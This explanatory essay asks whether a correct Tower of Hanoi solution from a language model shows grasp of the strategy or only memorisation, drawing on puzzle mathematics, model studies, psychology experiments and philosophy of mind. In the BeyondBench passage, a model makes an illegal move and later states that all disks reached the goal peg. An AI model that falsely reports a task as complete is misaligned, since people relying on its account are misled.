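# Does a correct move sequence show that an AI model understands a puzzle's strategy, or only that it has memorised solutions?

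## The puzzle, the model and the question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Researchers test these models on puzzles partly because a few lines of ordinary code can check a solution move by move. They often use the Tower of Hanoi, which is also one of the best-known puzzles in mathematics and programming courses. Its solutions appear on many web pages, and language models learn from web pages. A model that prints the right moves may therefore have worked them out, or it may be repeating a solution from its training text. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on an unpublished puzzle needs to know which.

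### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1883. It has three pegs and a number of disks, each a different size. All the disks start on the first peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the whole stack to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. An *instance* of the puzzle is a particular number of disks with a start position and a goal. A *move sequence* is the ordered list of moves that a solver submits.

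Seven moves are enough to solve the puzzle with three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3 (largest), and pegs A, B and C. The table lists each peg's disks from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From, to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
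| 4 | 3 | A to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The largest disk moves only once, at move 4, right in the middle. The three moves before it carry the two smaller disks from A to B, and the three moves after it carry them from B to C. Grinberg (2026), in *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics*, builds the general method from this observation. For *n* disks:

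1. Move the *n* − 1 smaller disks from A to B.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the *n* − 1 smaller disks from B to C.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller Hanoi puzzles with the pegs in different roles, and the same method solves them. A method that uses itself in this way is recursive. It ends because each round has one disk fewer, until only one is left, which can be moved directly. The largest disk never gets in the way because any other disk can lie on top of it. The recursive method is a *strategy*, meaning a procedure that chooses moves based on the goal and the current position, and so covers many instances.

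If *m*ₙ is the number of moves for *n* disks, then *m*ₙ = 2*m*ₙ₋₁ + 1, because the solver moves the stack of smaller disks twice and the largest disk once. Starting from zero moves for zero disks, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves for one to five disks, and 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks. (If the formula holds for *n* disks, then one more disk takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 moves, so it also holds for *n* + 1.) Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

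The method wins in 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Grinberg uses an argument about the largest disk to prove that no method is quicker. That disk has to leave A at some point, and when it does, no other disk can be on top of it. The peg it moves to must be empty, because any disk already there would be smaller. All the other disks must therefore be on the remaining peg, and stacking them there is itself a Hanoi puzzle with *n* − 1 disks, which takes at least *m*ₙ₋₁ moves. The same reasoning applies after the largest disk has moved for the last time, so every solution needs at least 2*m*ₙ₋₁ + 1 moves.

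The puzzle has only one shortest solution, so solvers who find it will give the same list of moves even if they used different procedures.

### How a language model prints the moves

A language model writes each move one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive generation. In symbols, if *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the tokens so far, the next one comes from the distribution *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). In the formal account in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the predictor receives the complete sequence at each step, so a model halfway through a Hanoi solution still has the question and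 all its earlier moves as input.

Researchers often ask for the moves in a compact format. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. The three-disk solution then begins [1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1]. Suppose a model has printed everything up to the last digit of the second move. The correct digit is 1, and 2 would be illegal because disk 1 is on that peg. The model could favour 1 because something inside it has registered where disk 1 went, or because the string of digits is familiar. The software has no built-in representation of the board, so if anything tracks the disks, it is either the printed text or a pattern in the model's internal numbers that training happened to produce.

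In *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted a seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves. Its first seven moves were exactly the three-disk solution in the table above. The shortest seven-disk solution also begins by moving the three smallest disks to C, so a reader who stopped after move 7 could not have told whether the model was reciting the three-disk solution or starting a sound seven-disk one. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on top of disk 3, and forty lines later it wrote that all the disks had reached peg C.

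### What is in the training text

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its prediction errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the data as examples from across the internet. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for desirable outputs.

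The Tower of Hanoi can appear in both pretraining and post-training data. *We should not describe LRM's as "thinking"* (2025), a post on the mathematics blog mathbabe, includes a guess that thousands of enthusiasts have written posts about the puzzle. For post-training, *RAISE* (2025), a paper on selecting instruction examples, reproduces one that asks for an algorithm to solve it. The example's answer gives the rules, the recursive method and a Python program.

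*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, partly to avoid mathematics benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Sean Goedecke objected in a blog post that a famous puzzle is worse in this respect, because its algorithm appears many times in that data. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the training data probably includes standard programs for their puzzles. Both sides may be right, because the recursive program is very common, while a written-out list of 1,023 moves is presumably much rarer. A web search cannot show which of this material a model has stored.

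The prompt can also contain the solution. Shojaee and colleagues gave their models the complete seven-move solution for three disks as an example of the format, so a model that gets the three-disk puzzle right may have only copied the answer.

Training a model to predict the next step does not guarantee that it learns a method, either. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on shortest solutions to instances with one to seven disks. Each model learned to predict the next position from the current position and the goal. The researchers then ran each model on its own predictions. The best one solved one of nine held-out instances, which had a single disk and needed a single move. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to the puzzle's recursive structure, which they think a direct mapping from one position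 to the next cannot represent. However, the dataset had only 42 instances, including the nine held out, so a shortage of examples could explain much of the result.

### What a reasoning model adds

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Much of this training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and rewards the model when its final answer is right.

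The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, then ground and finally drowned. A model without the extra step answers "sugar cube" and then forces each line of the riddle to fit that answer. The reasoning model works through the clues one at a time, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean.

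In its chain of thought, a model solving a Hanoi puzzle may state the recursive method, write down the position after each move, and start again after an illegal move. This text becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model doesn't have to produce the first move directly from the question. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens for this, and compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the chain of thought switched on and off.

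However, the model produces the scratch paper through the same next-token process as the answer. Explanations of the recursive method are at least as common on the web as lists of moves, and a model can reproduce either when it is familiar.

### Two solvers, and the cases between them

Two people might each solve the three-disk puzzle without a mistake. One has memorised the seven moves. The other can explain why the two smaller disks must first be stacked on the spare peg: the largest disk can't move while they are on top of it, and it needs an empty peg to move to. Their move sequences are the same, so an examiner who sees only the sequences has no grounds for giving them different marks.

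The mathbabe post draws nearly this contrast between a person and a machine. The blogger's 16-year-old son took about a minute to understand the puzzle and another two to find the general solution, after which he could have solved it for any number of disks. The post says the models are only "predicting the next word in someone's blog post", and that their failures at ten disks show this, since ten disks require no idea that nine don't. The comparison is a little unfair. The son had to find a method, whereas the models had to write out more than a thousand moves without an error, and many people who understand the puzzle would make a mistake somewhere in a sequence that long. Predicting the next word could also involve working something out, because the phrase describes what the model produces, not how it produces it.

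Research papers also often pose the question as a two-way choice. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. They ask whether models reason algorithmically, tracking positions and rules correctly from step to step, or match surface patterns from training. Their formal definition of reasoning requires every move to be legal and the last position to be the goal. The person who learned the list by heart fully meets that definition on any single instance.

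The two-way choice also leaves out the most ordinary case, the student who read the recursive method in a textbook and now carries it out correctly. That student did not discover anything, but is not reciting moves either. At least four routes to a correct solution need separate names:

- *Verbatim recall* is the output of a stored solution, token by token, without computing it from the puzzle's rules.
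- *Template recall* is the output of a familiar solution pattern that surface resemblance triggers, whether or not the pattern fits the instance.
- A *recalled algorithm* is a general method that the solver learned from texts and then executes on the instance at hand.
- *Derivation* is working out a solution from the rules and the goal, without relying on a stored solution or a stored method for that puzzle.

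If the goal were peg B instead of peg C, a solver relying on template recall might print the usual seven moves and finish on the wrong peg. A solver that recalled the algorithm would still reach peg B, provided it swapped the roles of pegs B and C.

There is some evidence that models use more than one of these routes. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its output, and it finds them even for pieces of arithmetic. Verbatim recall would produce such matches, but a match proves only that the text was there to copy. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how strongly individual training documents influenced a model's answers. Factual answers depended on particular documents, whereas the influence on reasoning answers was spread more widely across documents that described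 or applied a similar procedure. That looks more like a recalled algorithm than verbatim recall. Derivation is the hardest of the four routes to establish for such a famous puzzle, because almost any model has had the chance to read the method.

A single answer can also mix these routes. In *Programming Puzzles*, Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, the Tower of Hanoi without naming it. The prompt contained five other puzzles with their solutions as examples, followed by a short program that checks a list of Hanoi moves. Codex wrote a correct recursive program, adapted it to the checker's representation of the pegs, and added a comment with a link to Wikipedia's article on the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers replaced the word "disks" in the variable names with something uninformative, Codex no longer seemed able to solve the puzzle.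 The program it had written would work for any number of disks, but whether Codex produced it appears to have depended on that one word.

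## Why different procedures produce the same moves

Perfect solvers of the standard Tower of Hanoi all print the same list because of the puzzle itself, as a short proof shows.

### Only one shortest solution

The proof is by induction, which means proving the smallest case and then showing that each larger case follows from the one before. With one disk, the only shortest solution is to move it straight to the goal. Suppose that *n* − 1 disks have exactly one shortest solution between any two pegs, and take any shortest solution that moves *n* disks from peg A to peg C. It has 2*m*ₙ₋₁ + 1 moves, where *m*ₙ₋₁ is the minimum number of moves for *n* − 1 disks.

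Grinberg's argument about the largest disk already accounts for all but one of those moves, because the smaller disks need at least *m*ₙ₋₁ to clear its way and at least *m*ₙ₋₁ more to join it on C. The largest disk therefore moves exactly once, from A to C, and the smaller disks must all be on B at that point. So the solution consists of a shortest transfer of the smaller disks from A to B, the largest disk's move, and a shortest transfer of the smaller disks from B to C. By assumption, there is only one shortest way to make each transfer, so *n* disks also have only one shortest solution.

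The proof requires all the disks to start on one peg and finish on one peg. If disk 1 starts on B and disk 2 on A, a solver can swap them in three moves in two ways: disk 2 to C, disk 1 to A and disk 2 to B, or disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B and disk 1 to A. Two perfect solvers could therefore give different answers here, though they couldn't on the standard puzzle.

### Four procedures, one list

Four very different procedures all produce the seven-move solution for three disks.

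The simplest is a stored list. The solver prints seven moves from memory and never considers where the disks are. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would hold whole conversations in this way.)

Goal recursion is a version of the recursive method that a person might use while playing. As Altmann and Trafton (2002) describe it, the solver starts with the largest disk that is out of place, then works out where each smaller disk in turn must go to avoid blocking the one before. For example, if disk 3 must go to C, then disk 2 must go to B, so disk 1 must go to C. Nothing is on top of disk 1, so the solver moves it.

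With the cyclic rule, the solver needs no goals after the start. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk one step around the circle of pegs, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. With an odd number of disks, the smallest disk goes from A to C to B and back to A, and with an even number it goes the other way.

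The binary rule needs only a counter. The solver writes the move number *m* in binary and finds the rightmost 1. Its position, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Each disk always moves in the same direction around the pegs, and disks next to each other in size move in opposite directions.

| Move | Goal recursion: goals waiting | Cyclic rule | Binary rule | Stored list, and output of all four |
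|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to C, 2 to B, 1 to C | smallest disk, A to C | 001, disk 1 | disk 1, A to C |
| 2 | 3 to C, 2 to B | only other legal move | 010, disk 2 | disk 2, A to B |
| 3 | 3 to C, 1 to B | smallest disk, C to B | 011, disk 1 | disk 1, C to B |
| 4 | 3 to C | only other legal move | 100, disk 3 | disk 3, A to C |
| 5 | 2 to C, 1 to A | smallest disk, B to A | 101, disk 1 | disk 1, B to A |
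| 6 | 2 to C | only other legal move | 110, disk 2 | disk 2, B to C |
| 7 | 1 to C | smallest disk, A to C | 111, disk 1 | disk 1, A to C |

The procedures produce the same moves for any number of disks. A shortest solution never moves the same disk twice in a row, because one move would have done. When the smallest disk stays put, there is at most one legal move, and a second such move in a row would undo the first, so the smallest disk has to move every other turn. It also always moves in the same direction around the circle of pegs. The two smaller transfers, from A to B and from B to C, go the same way around the circle, so if the smallest disk keeps one direction within each transfer, it keeps that direction throughout.

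The binary rule works because the largest disk moves at the halfway point, move 2ⁿ⁻¹, which in binary is a 1 followed by zeros. The second half moves the smaller disks in the same order as the first half, and adding 2ⁿ⁻¹ to a move number from the first half puts a 1 at the front and leaves the lowest 1 where it was.

A solver with the binary rule could print move 700 of the ten-disk solution without knowing any of the 699 moves before it. In binary, 700 is 1010111100, which ends in two zeros, so the move belongs to disk 3. That disk has already moved 87 times, or 29 full circuits of the three pegs, so it is back on peg A. With ten disks, its next move is to peg B.

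### Simon's strategies and what they demand

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with people. Herbert Simon's 1975 paper *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills* analysed the ways of solving this puzzle. Skills are functionally equivalent when they do the same job by different means. Goldwater's lecture slides *Cognitive Modeling* (2010) list Simon's strategies as rote learning, breaking the puzzle into smaller towers, and two simpler strategies in which features of the changing board trigger each move. Altmann and Trafton also trace a move-pattern strategy to Simon. These strategies make very different demands on a solver's memory and eyesight.

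Someone solving the puzzle by rote has to remember the whole list of moves and their place in it, but doesn't need to see the disks. The same list would not solve a puzzle with one more disk.

According to Welsh and Huizinga's account of Simon's paper in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task* (2005), goal recursion doesn't require looking at the disks either. The solver needs to know only which goals are still pending, and in what order. Keeping track of them is harder than it sounds, because with four disks, three goals are already pending when the solver makes the first move. Altmann and Trafton point out that the solver needs the goal for disk 3 again only after move 2, five to ten seconds after setting it, with other thinking in between. A solver who has forgotten it can work it out again by looking at the board, using perception instead of memory.

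The perceptual strategy relies on the board from the start. The solver finds the next disk that belongs on the goal peg, clears smaller disks off both that disk and the goal peg, and then moves the disk. When Fum and Del Missier programmed this strategy in *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, they found that clearing one peg can block the other, so the solver may go back and forth forever. They had to add a memory for subgoals to break the loop. Welsh and Huizinga write that even in Simon's more sophisticated version, the solver has no notion of building a smaller tower on the spare peg and often makes an educated guess between two legal moves. A solver that guesses right every time still produces a perfect move sequence.

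Some perceptual strategies are more likely to fail at particular moves. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* describes a strategy of choosing moves only to make the position look closer to the goal, which avoids taking a disk off the goal peg. Move 3 in the table takes a disk off that peg.

Move patterns demand the least of the solver. To follow the cyclic rule, the solver remembers a direction and whether the smallest disk has just moved, and looks at the board to find the other legal move. The pattern that Altmann and Trafton describe is simpler still. After moving disk 2, the solver puts disk 1 on top of it. People learn this quickly without being taught.

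### What experiments on people added

If the moves don't reveal the strategy, an experimenter can ask the solver to describe it. Welsh and Huizinga gave 81 students sixty different four-disk problems and afterwards asked how they would solve one with a full tower. They looked for four elements of goal recursion in the answers: move the largest disk to its goal first, get the smaller disks out of the way, stack them on the open peg, and repeat. Only 32% of the students stated all four. The number of elements a student stated correlated with accuracy at 0.45, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Students who stated fewer than four still solved about 40 of the 60 problems in the minimum number of moves, compared with about 46 for those who stated all four.

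The explanations did carry some information about students' scores. The best single predictor was the idea of stacking the smaller disks on the open peg, which also distinguishes goal recursion from the perceptual strategies. But the ability to explain a strategy doesn't always match the ability to use it. Welsh and Huizinga recount an earlier experiment in which students who had been taught a form of the recursive strategy did no better than students who had explored the puzzle on their own, although the explorers could explain less of it. Fum and Del Missier also raise the problem that asking people to talk while they play can change how they play.

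Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, studied think-aloud records of three people solving the five-disk puzzle. All three began with what the researchers call guided trial and error. Two began to notice small towers that they could treat as units, and switched to the recursive strategy within a single move. The third solved the puzzle without ever switching.

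Guided trial and error consists of two prohibitions: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it last came from. A solver who obeyed both strictly would have no choices left after the first move, because the smallest disk would have to move every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, which is the cyclic rule. If the first move were chosen at random, this solver would produce the perfect list half the time, for any number of disks, and would otherwise build the tower on the wrong peg. Real people sometimes lapse; Fum and Del Missier estimated that their participants followed two very similar prohibitions in 90% to 93% of the cases where they applied. Still, a perfect solution is compatible even with a method that psychologists classify as trial and error.

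The time a player takes over each move is better evidence of strategy than the moves themselves. Altmann and Trafton analysed timings that other researchers had collected from people solving four-disk problems in the fewest possible moves. The players took 9.7 seconds over move 1, 6.6 over move 9 and 5.4 over move 13, and between 2.0 and 3.1 seconds over each of the others. The long pauses come at the start and just after a large disk has reached its goal, when the player has to plan how to free the next one. They get shorter as fewer disks remain. However, the experimenters had steered these players towards goal recursion, so the timings show what that strategy looks like in people, not how many would choose it unprompted.

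In *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie found a similar pattern in moves and timing. Some students solved a four-disk puzzle on a computer screen, and others solved it in their heads with only a picture of the starting position. Among those who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in the number of moves. But the students working in their heads took an average of 14.0 seconds per move, compared with 7.6 on the screen. Those who had only worked in their heads also reported more "remembering move sequences". Fansher and colleagues treat this as similar to goal recursion, which seems to read too much into the reports, since a student reciting a memorised list could have given the same answer.

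A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so its printed list has no pauses to measure.

Mistakes can also help distinguish between theories that fit perfect solutions equally well. Altmann and Trafton compared two computer simulations of goal recursion, one in which goals fade from memory and one with a flawless store of goals. Both fitted the pauses equally well, but only the version with fading goals makes wrong moves, as people do. On four-disk problems, which take at least 15 moves, it predicted an average of 17.7, and people averaged 19.2. On five-disk problems, which take at least 31, it predicted 50.6, and people averaged 53.5.

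Mistakes don't always reveal which strategy a player used, though. Fum and Del Missier gave people eight different four-disk problems and checked which simulated strategies made about as many errors as the players did. Among players told to use as few moves as possible, the perceptual strategy fitted all eight problems, a strategy with limited look-ahead fitted five, and Altmann and Trafton's model fitted four.

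### The list as evidence

Probability theory gives an exact way to say how much a correct list should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester is choosing between two hypotheses, derivation and recall. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the moves = odds before × P(moves | derivation) ÷ P(moves | recall),

where the odds are those of derivation against recall, and P(moves | recall) is the probability that a solver relying on recall would print those moves. Statisticians call the result of the division the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, whatever the tester believed beforehand.

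Suppose a tester initially thinks recall is four times as likely as derivation, so the odds of derivation are 1 to 4. The model then solves the standard three-disk puzzle. If a correct move list is nearly certain under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 4. The correct answer might even count slightly against derivation, because a solver who works out each move can slip. If derivation succeeds 85% of the time and recall always does, the ratio is 0.85.

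Now the tester alters the instance so that the famous list no longer solves it. Suppose, for illustration, that a solver relying on recall has a 0.05 chance of success, perhaps because the altered version also appears in its training data, and that one relying on derivation has a 0.85 chance. If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.05 = 17. The odds of derivation rise from 1:4 to 17:4, a probability of about 81%. If the model fails, the ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.16, and the probability of derivation falls from 20% to about 4%.

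The strength of this evidence depends on the 0.05 probability that recall would solve the altered puzzle. If that puzzle is common enough that recall would succeed 40% of the time, the ratio drops to about 2.

The calculation also leaves out a solver that learned the general method from a textbook. Such a solver should do about as well on the altered puzzle as one that derived the method itself. Suppose the tester's starting probabilities are 60% for verbatim recall, 30% for a recalled algorithm and 10% for derivation, with success rates of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.85. If the model solves the altered puzzle, these probabilities become about 8%, 69% and 23%. A recalled algorithm is still exactly three times as likely as derivation, so the success is good evidence that the model computed something, but not evidence of where it got the method.

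### Do moves ever give evidence of reasons?

A correct answer to one well-known instance of a puzzle gives almost no evidence about why the model chose those moves. Every serious hypothesis about the model predicts the same moves, so the likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses is close to 1.

Memorisation becomes a much less likely explanation for correct moves when the tester uses many new instances. In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order on each peg, so *n* disks have 3ⁿ legal positions. Three disks have 27 positions, which make 702 pairs of different starts and goals. Ten disks have 59,049 positions and nearly 3.5 billion pairs. A solver could in principle have stored an answer for every pair, but one that keeps succeeding on randomly drawn pairs is much more likely to be using some general procedure.

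Psychologists use varied problems for much the same reason. Fum and Del Missier note that if people practise only a single problem, their improvement could be rote memorisation. Vakil and Heled (2016), in *The effect of constant versus varied training on transfer*, trained 84 young adults on the puzzle under constant or varied conditions. Those with varied training did better when the task changed.

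Successes on several new instances can be weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios suggests. Two successes with a ratio of 17 each give a combined ratio of 289 only if they are independent under each hypothesis. If the training data contained one page with solutions to all the altered puzzles, a model that had memorised the page would get them all right, and the second success would add very little evidence.

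Testing more instances also can't distinguish between procedures that produce the same moves on all of them. Goal recursion and the cyclic rule give the same moves for every full tower, so testing every size from one disk to twenty would not show which one a solver was using. An irregular starting position could distinguish them, because the cyclic rule as stated works only for full towers.

A solver that remembers its pending goals and one that works them out again from the board after each move will make the same moves on every instance of a puzzle, as long as neither makes a mistake. Altmann and Trafton simulated both versions and compared them with people's timings. On four-disk problems, the version that worked out its goals again came reasonably close to the human pauses, with only move 5 noticeably too slow. On five-disk problems, the version with memory accounted for 95% of the variation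 in the pauses, and the version without it accounted for 52%.

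## What it would mean to understand the strategy

Two solvers can make the same moves on every instance of a puzzle but use different internal processes to choose them. Whether that difference matters depends on what "understanding" means. People debating whether language models understand use two standards, and what counts as proof differs between them.

### Ability or process

On the *ability view*, understanding the Tower of Hanoi strategy means being able to reliably solve the puzzle from new starting positions and with new goals, explain why the smaller disks must go to the spare peg, and find and repair a wrong move. Someone who holds this view would accept a long enough record of such performances as proof, whatever produced them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a view of this kind about intelligence. In a passage that Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle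 says that judging whether a performance is intelligent means inquiring into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not into its causes.

The *process view* requires the same performances and also the right kind of internal procedure. For the Tower of Hanoi, that procedure might track the disks and choose each move because of the goal. Success is then only indirect evidence of understanding, so a tester may also want to look inside the model. Block defends a strong form of this view, called psychologism. It holds that two systems could be such that they would behave identically in any circumstances, yet only one is intelligent, because they process information differently.

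The process view allows a solver to work differently from people. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds use quite different mechanisms, and thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent.

### Block's lookup table

Block's example is a machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour, a version of the test of machine intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Before the test, programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would answer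 sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Block argues that a program with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, in reply to the objection that any program's intelligence could be credited to its programmers. His machine, by contrast, makes a clever pun only if a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his games are brilliant but are no evidence that he can play chess.

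Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by accident rather than by copying, because searching a list is such simple processing.

### Could the table exist?

The table would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn, even with a vocabulary of mostly common words.

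Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could cover. Each extra bit in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of *S* bits can cover log₂(*S*) ÷ *r* seconds of conversation, where *r* is the number of bits spoken per second. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, *r* is about 16.7. A table the size of the universe, packed as densely as physics could conceivably allow, would cover about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the table reduces this to about 27 seconds.

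Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right about definitions. But someone testing a real model wants to know how that model produced its answers, and can rule out any explanation that needs more storage than the universe holds.

Another way to defend the ability view is to add a condition about storage. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, considers a definition on which an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already objected that any such condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adds one concedes his point. Shieber accepts that the condition is about processing but argues that an outside test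 can still show that a system meets it, because physics limits how much the system can store and random questions can establish its ability to reply sensibly.

The second half of that argument can be expressed as a formula. Suppose a solver counts as having a general ability if it is right on at least half of all possible inputs. If a tester draws *k* inputs at random, the probability that a solver without the ability gets more than three quarters of them right is less than *e* to the power −*k*/16. This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

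McDermott also questions whether the table would be unintelligent. Suppose a computer program could model a person's mind. Over one hour it could pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table with exactly the same behaviour. If the program has beliefs, he argues, we can't assume that the conversion destroys them. This argument is less persuasive for a small puzzle. A programmer could run the recursive Hanoi program once for three disks and save the seven moves. The saved file would give the right answer, but nothing in it would choose a move based on the goal.

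### When the puzzle is small

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, moves the argument to arithmetic, where it is easier to see which tables are feasible. A person who can't add sits in a room and uses a book to sum lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that gave the sum of every possible list couldn't exist, because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. But a pamphlet could hold the sums of single digits and four short procedures for combining them and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who learned the pamphlet would really be adding, even without realising that the symbols stood for numbers.

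A table of sums for only two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could build at the time. Someone who memorised it would give correct sums without knowing how to add, because looking up an answer in one step doesn't suggest a method for adding longer lists.

By this measure, the Tower of Hanoi is a small puzzle as testers usually pose it. The standard solutions for every size from one disk to twenty total 2,097,130 moves, which would fit in a modest file. A table covering all 702 pairs of different starts and goals with three disks would be smaller still, and no test limited to three-disk instances could distinguish it from a solver that used the strategy. Anybody could build such a table, so this much of Block's argument survives the objection about size.

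Even with ten disks, a table giving the next move for each of the nearly 3.5 billion pairs of positions would fit on a phone. But the number of pairs grows roughly as 9ⁿ for n disks, and at 21 disks it passes 10²⁰. A tester could therefore draw random positions with 30 disks, where the table would be too large to store, and ask only for the next move, since a full solution can take more than a billion moves. No position has more than three legal moves, so a guesser would be right about a third of the time and the pass mark would have to be well above that.

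A solver that passed this test would have a compact procedure, but might not understand why the procedure works. The cyclic rule fits in two sentences and solves a full tower of any size. Someone who has learned it can solve those towers in much the same sense that the person with the pamphlet can add, but may not know why the smallest disk has to keep moving round the pegs.

### A scale for understanding an algorithm

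In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) propose a scale that separates carrying out an algorithm from knowing why it works. They take the ability view, defining understanding by what a person or model can do with its stored representation of the algorithm. The scale has five levels, and the top two split into a mathematical branch (a) and a language branch (b). Their examples use the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division with remainders. The last column of the table gives comparable questions about the Tower of Hanoi.

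| Level | What the solver can do | Euclidean algorithm | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | Find the divisor for 24 and 15 | Solve two disks |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the algorithm's steps | Show each step for 462 and 948 | Solve five disks, giving the subgoal behind each move |
| 3. Representation | Write general instructions | Write code for any two integers | Write code for any number of disks |
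| 4a. Exemplification | Find an input with a given property | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 | Give a start from which the largest disk never has to move |
| 4b. Explanation | Explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Explain it to a student who struggles with division | Explain to a child why the spare peg is needed |
| 5a. Extrapolation | Work out whether a change alters the result | Does doubling the larger number always add steps? | If the smallest disk went round the other way, would the tower still reach C? |
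| 5b. Counterfactual reasoning | Explain what a change does | Why do neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most steps? | How does the solution change if the goal is B? |

Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels. A correct list of Hanoi moves on its own is evidence for Level 1 and perhaps part of Level 2.

They tried the scale on students from university algorithms courses. Each student answered five questions about either the Euclidean algorithm or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the maximum flow through a network by adding one path at a time. The researchers excluded students who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who left most of the survey blank, which left 23 of the original 34. They scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score fell with each successive question, and doctoral students scored higher than undergraduates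 on the last two, as we would expect if the scale measures depth of understanding.

Three OpenAI models from the first half of 2024, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each took thirty randomised quizzes per algorithm. Reid and Vempala report detailed scores for the Euclidean algorithm. On the four kinds of question at the top two levels, GPT-4 averaged between 1.47 and 1.93, GPT-3.5 between 0.17 and 1.00, and doctoral students between 1.83 and 2.00.

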